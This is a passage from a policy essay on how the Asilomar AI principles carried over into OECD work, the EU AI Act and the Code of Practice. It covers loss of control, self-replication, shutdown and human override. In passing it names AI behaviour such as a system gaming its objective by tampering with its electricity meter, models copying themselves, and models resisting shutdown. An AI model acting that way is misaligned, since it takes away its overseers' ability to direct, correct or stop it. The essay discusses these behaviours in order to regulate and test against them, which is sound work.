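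At the expert group's November 2024 meeting, members heard that senior officials in the OECD's Global Strategy Group had used their scenarios as a key input when discussing the future of AI governance. Members also considered a proposal to study AI "red lines", a term that industry representatives had reportedly got removed from the EU guidelines five years earlier. One expert warned that bans can also block useful applications. According to the OECD (2025), members discussed how to publish despite internal disagreement, and one suggested reporting the range of opinions instead of seeking consensus, an approach that might have let the EU's experts keep more of their passage on long-term concerns.

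*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), published in February 2026, went further than any earlier OECD publication on the subject. It sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats AGI and superintelligence as variants of the fourth. It concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four by 2030. This very nearly applies principle 19, since it assumes no upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios.

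The fastest scenario helps to explain why principle 22 refers to "rapidly" increasing quality. In that scenario, the length of task an AI system can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the second takes 6.3 and the third about 5.7. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 70 months. No real technology could double infinitely often in under six years, and the extrapolation runs only to 2030. Still, a modest, steady acceleration would leave a regulator less time before each doubling.

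The working paper doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The OECD has so far added nothing from it to the Recommendation.

### The EU guidelines after 2019

The EU's expert group published its revised assessment list in July 2020, after the public trial, and the group's mandate then ended. The list has no question about AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. Developers do check whether their system has a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. They also consider whether a system that keeps learning might find unusual ways to score well on its objective, as the warehouse system would by tampering with its electricity meter. That question covers part of principle 10, but a one-sentence answer is enough and no one is required to read it.

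The guidelines next appear in recital 27 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties of its own. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements and briefly explains all of them except accountability, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It encourages developers to apply them where possible and to use them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. It omits the guidelines' paragraph on longer-term concerns.

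Several of the seven requirements also became binding in the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. These rules take effect later than those for the largest AI models. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output, stop it, or decide not to use it, which makes much of Asilomar 16 a legal requirement. The high-risk list also includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law, which restores a reference to courts that the 2019 guidelines had dropped.

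The Act does nothing for principle 18, on an arms race in autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Loss of control and self-replication in the AI Act

The most important change for the long-term principles is the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Some of these models carry "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's exceptional capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

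Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists examples of systemic risk, including unintended problems of control over a model and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 governments had described self-replication in almost the same words in their code of conduct of October 2023, and the White House had included it in voluntary commitments by seven AI companies in July of that year. As with the OECD's shutdown clause, the nearest documented sources are therefore international talks in 2023. Several leaders of the companies involved had been at Asilomar, but this doesn't show that the wording came from there.

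The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes. Signatories must state in advance what levels of risk they consider acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within those levels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

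| Asilomar principle | EU guidelines, 2019 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 19, capability caution | Recast | Absent |
| 20, importance | Absent | Absent |
| 21, risks | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Absent | Narrowed |
| 23, common good | Absent | Absent |

Principle 21 is graded as narrowed in both columns, but the law is much closer to it than the guidelines are. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which settles the doubt about what the guidelines meant by the "magnitude" of a risk. Measures in the Code must be proportionate to both probability and severity. The duty is also binding, as the "must" in principle 21 suggests it should be. The law still narrows the principle because the duty applies only to certain models and does not single out existential risk.

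Principle 22 is the clearest case of a missing clause coming back, although it did so in a different document. The guidelines still have the text of April 2019, and a company that follows only them has no reason to consider self-replication. The law also has gaps. A small self-improving system could fall below the training threshold, though the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk for other reasons. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin in a laboratory, before there was a product to regulate. It is not clear how far the duties apply there.

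The EU's experts wrote in 2018 that AGI was possible only in a "very distant future", and they had more reason to postpone the subject then than anyone has now. Hobbs and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems were already advancing the algorithms used to develop AI and producing synthetic data to train other models. They thought growing help from AI coding assistants could contribute to faster progress by 2030. They also gave reasons to doubt that this would become a self-sustaining loop. Shortages of computing power and energy could limit progress however good the software became, and new ideas could become harder to find. AI systems often struggled with problems unlike those in their training data. In one randomised trial, coding assistants did not make expert programmers more productive in their own field, although other studies found gains. That trial tested tools from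 early 2025, and the paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, so its findings on current weaknesses may soon be out of date. The evidence doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is imminent, but it no longer looks safe to assume, as the experts did, that it is very distant.

### Who should benefit from superintelligence

Principle 23 sets conditions on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

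These conditions replace principle 23's requirements about purpose and beneficiaries with requirements about safety and consent. A superintelligence could meet the safety condition and still belong to a single company, although the public might refuse its support unless the gains were shared. Even the organisation that coordinated the Asilomar list has therefore made who benefits a secondary concern.

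Russell signed the statement, although the OECD group he co-chairs apparently agreed that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful. The two positions are compatible, because a ban on superintelligence would leave most advanced AI legal.

No OECD or EU text has a clause on who should benefit from superintelligence. The 2026 copy of the Recommendation still has only the general 2019 wording on sharing AI's benefits. The AI Act and the Code of Practice deal with the dangers of powerful models and leave the distribution of their profits to other policies. The nearest passages come from the OECD's work on AI futures. In 2023 its staff listed AI benefits that "accrue to a select few" among the undesirable futures. The 2024 policy paper warned that whoever controls key AI systems might turn that control into political power, and recommended preventing excessive concentration. Governments have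 probably gone no further because a binding version of principle 23 would require the first country to build a superintelligence to share the advantage with its rivals.

### The old objection in its present form

Some critics still think that official texts should not address AGI and superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems on people, argued this in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, and they object mainly to the outsized attention that AGI and superintelligence receive. Their paper develops the concern behind Floridi's and Weld's earlier complaints about distraction.

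They argue that debates about AGI treat it as inevitable, so people discuss how to align a superintelligence and no longer ask whether anyone should build one. They also object to the calculations behind such debates. A survey of researchers about an unprecedented event collects personal opinions, not objective probabilities like a frequency observed over many coin tosses. Multiplying the resulting estimates by an almost unlimited number of future lives makes extinction outweigh every present harm, including violations of rights that many people think nobody should trade off.

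They next argue that a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because either the technology stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. In their view, the worry also makes the company look responsible and helps it avoid questions about the harm it does now. They also cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment.

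The criticism that superintelligence is treated as inevitable applies more to some company leaders than to the Asilomar principles. Principle 19 warns against assuming a limit to AI's capabilities, but it doesn't predict that AI will pass that limit. The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, published a month after the AlgorithmWatch paper, makes sense only if people can still choose not to build superintelligence. The call also weakens the argument about interests, because a prohibition would stop companies from building what some of them say is their main goal.

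The argument about probabilities is stronger, and it applies directly to principle 21, as Lin pointed out in 2017. But leaving extinction out of a text also relies on an estimate that the chance is too small to matter, and that estimate has no better evidence behind it. A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty by testing for specific abilities. Engineers can investigate, without estimating how many people will ever live, whether a model can copy itself to another computer or resists attempts to shut it down. The Code of Practice relies partly on such tests.

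The AI Act also shows that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm in one law, since it bans some forms of social scoring and manipulation and also regulates loss of control. This doesn't answer the complaint about research money, because a dollar spent on alignment can't also pay for an investigation into biased hiring software. But the disagreement over the wording of official principles is smaller than it looks. Loi and colleagues want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", and a working way to shut down a dangerous system would be one.
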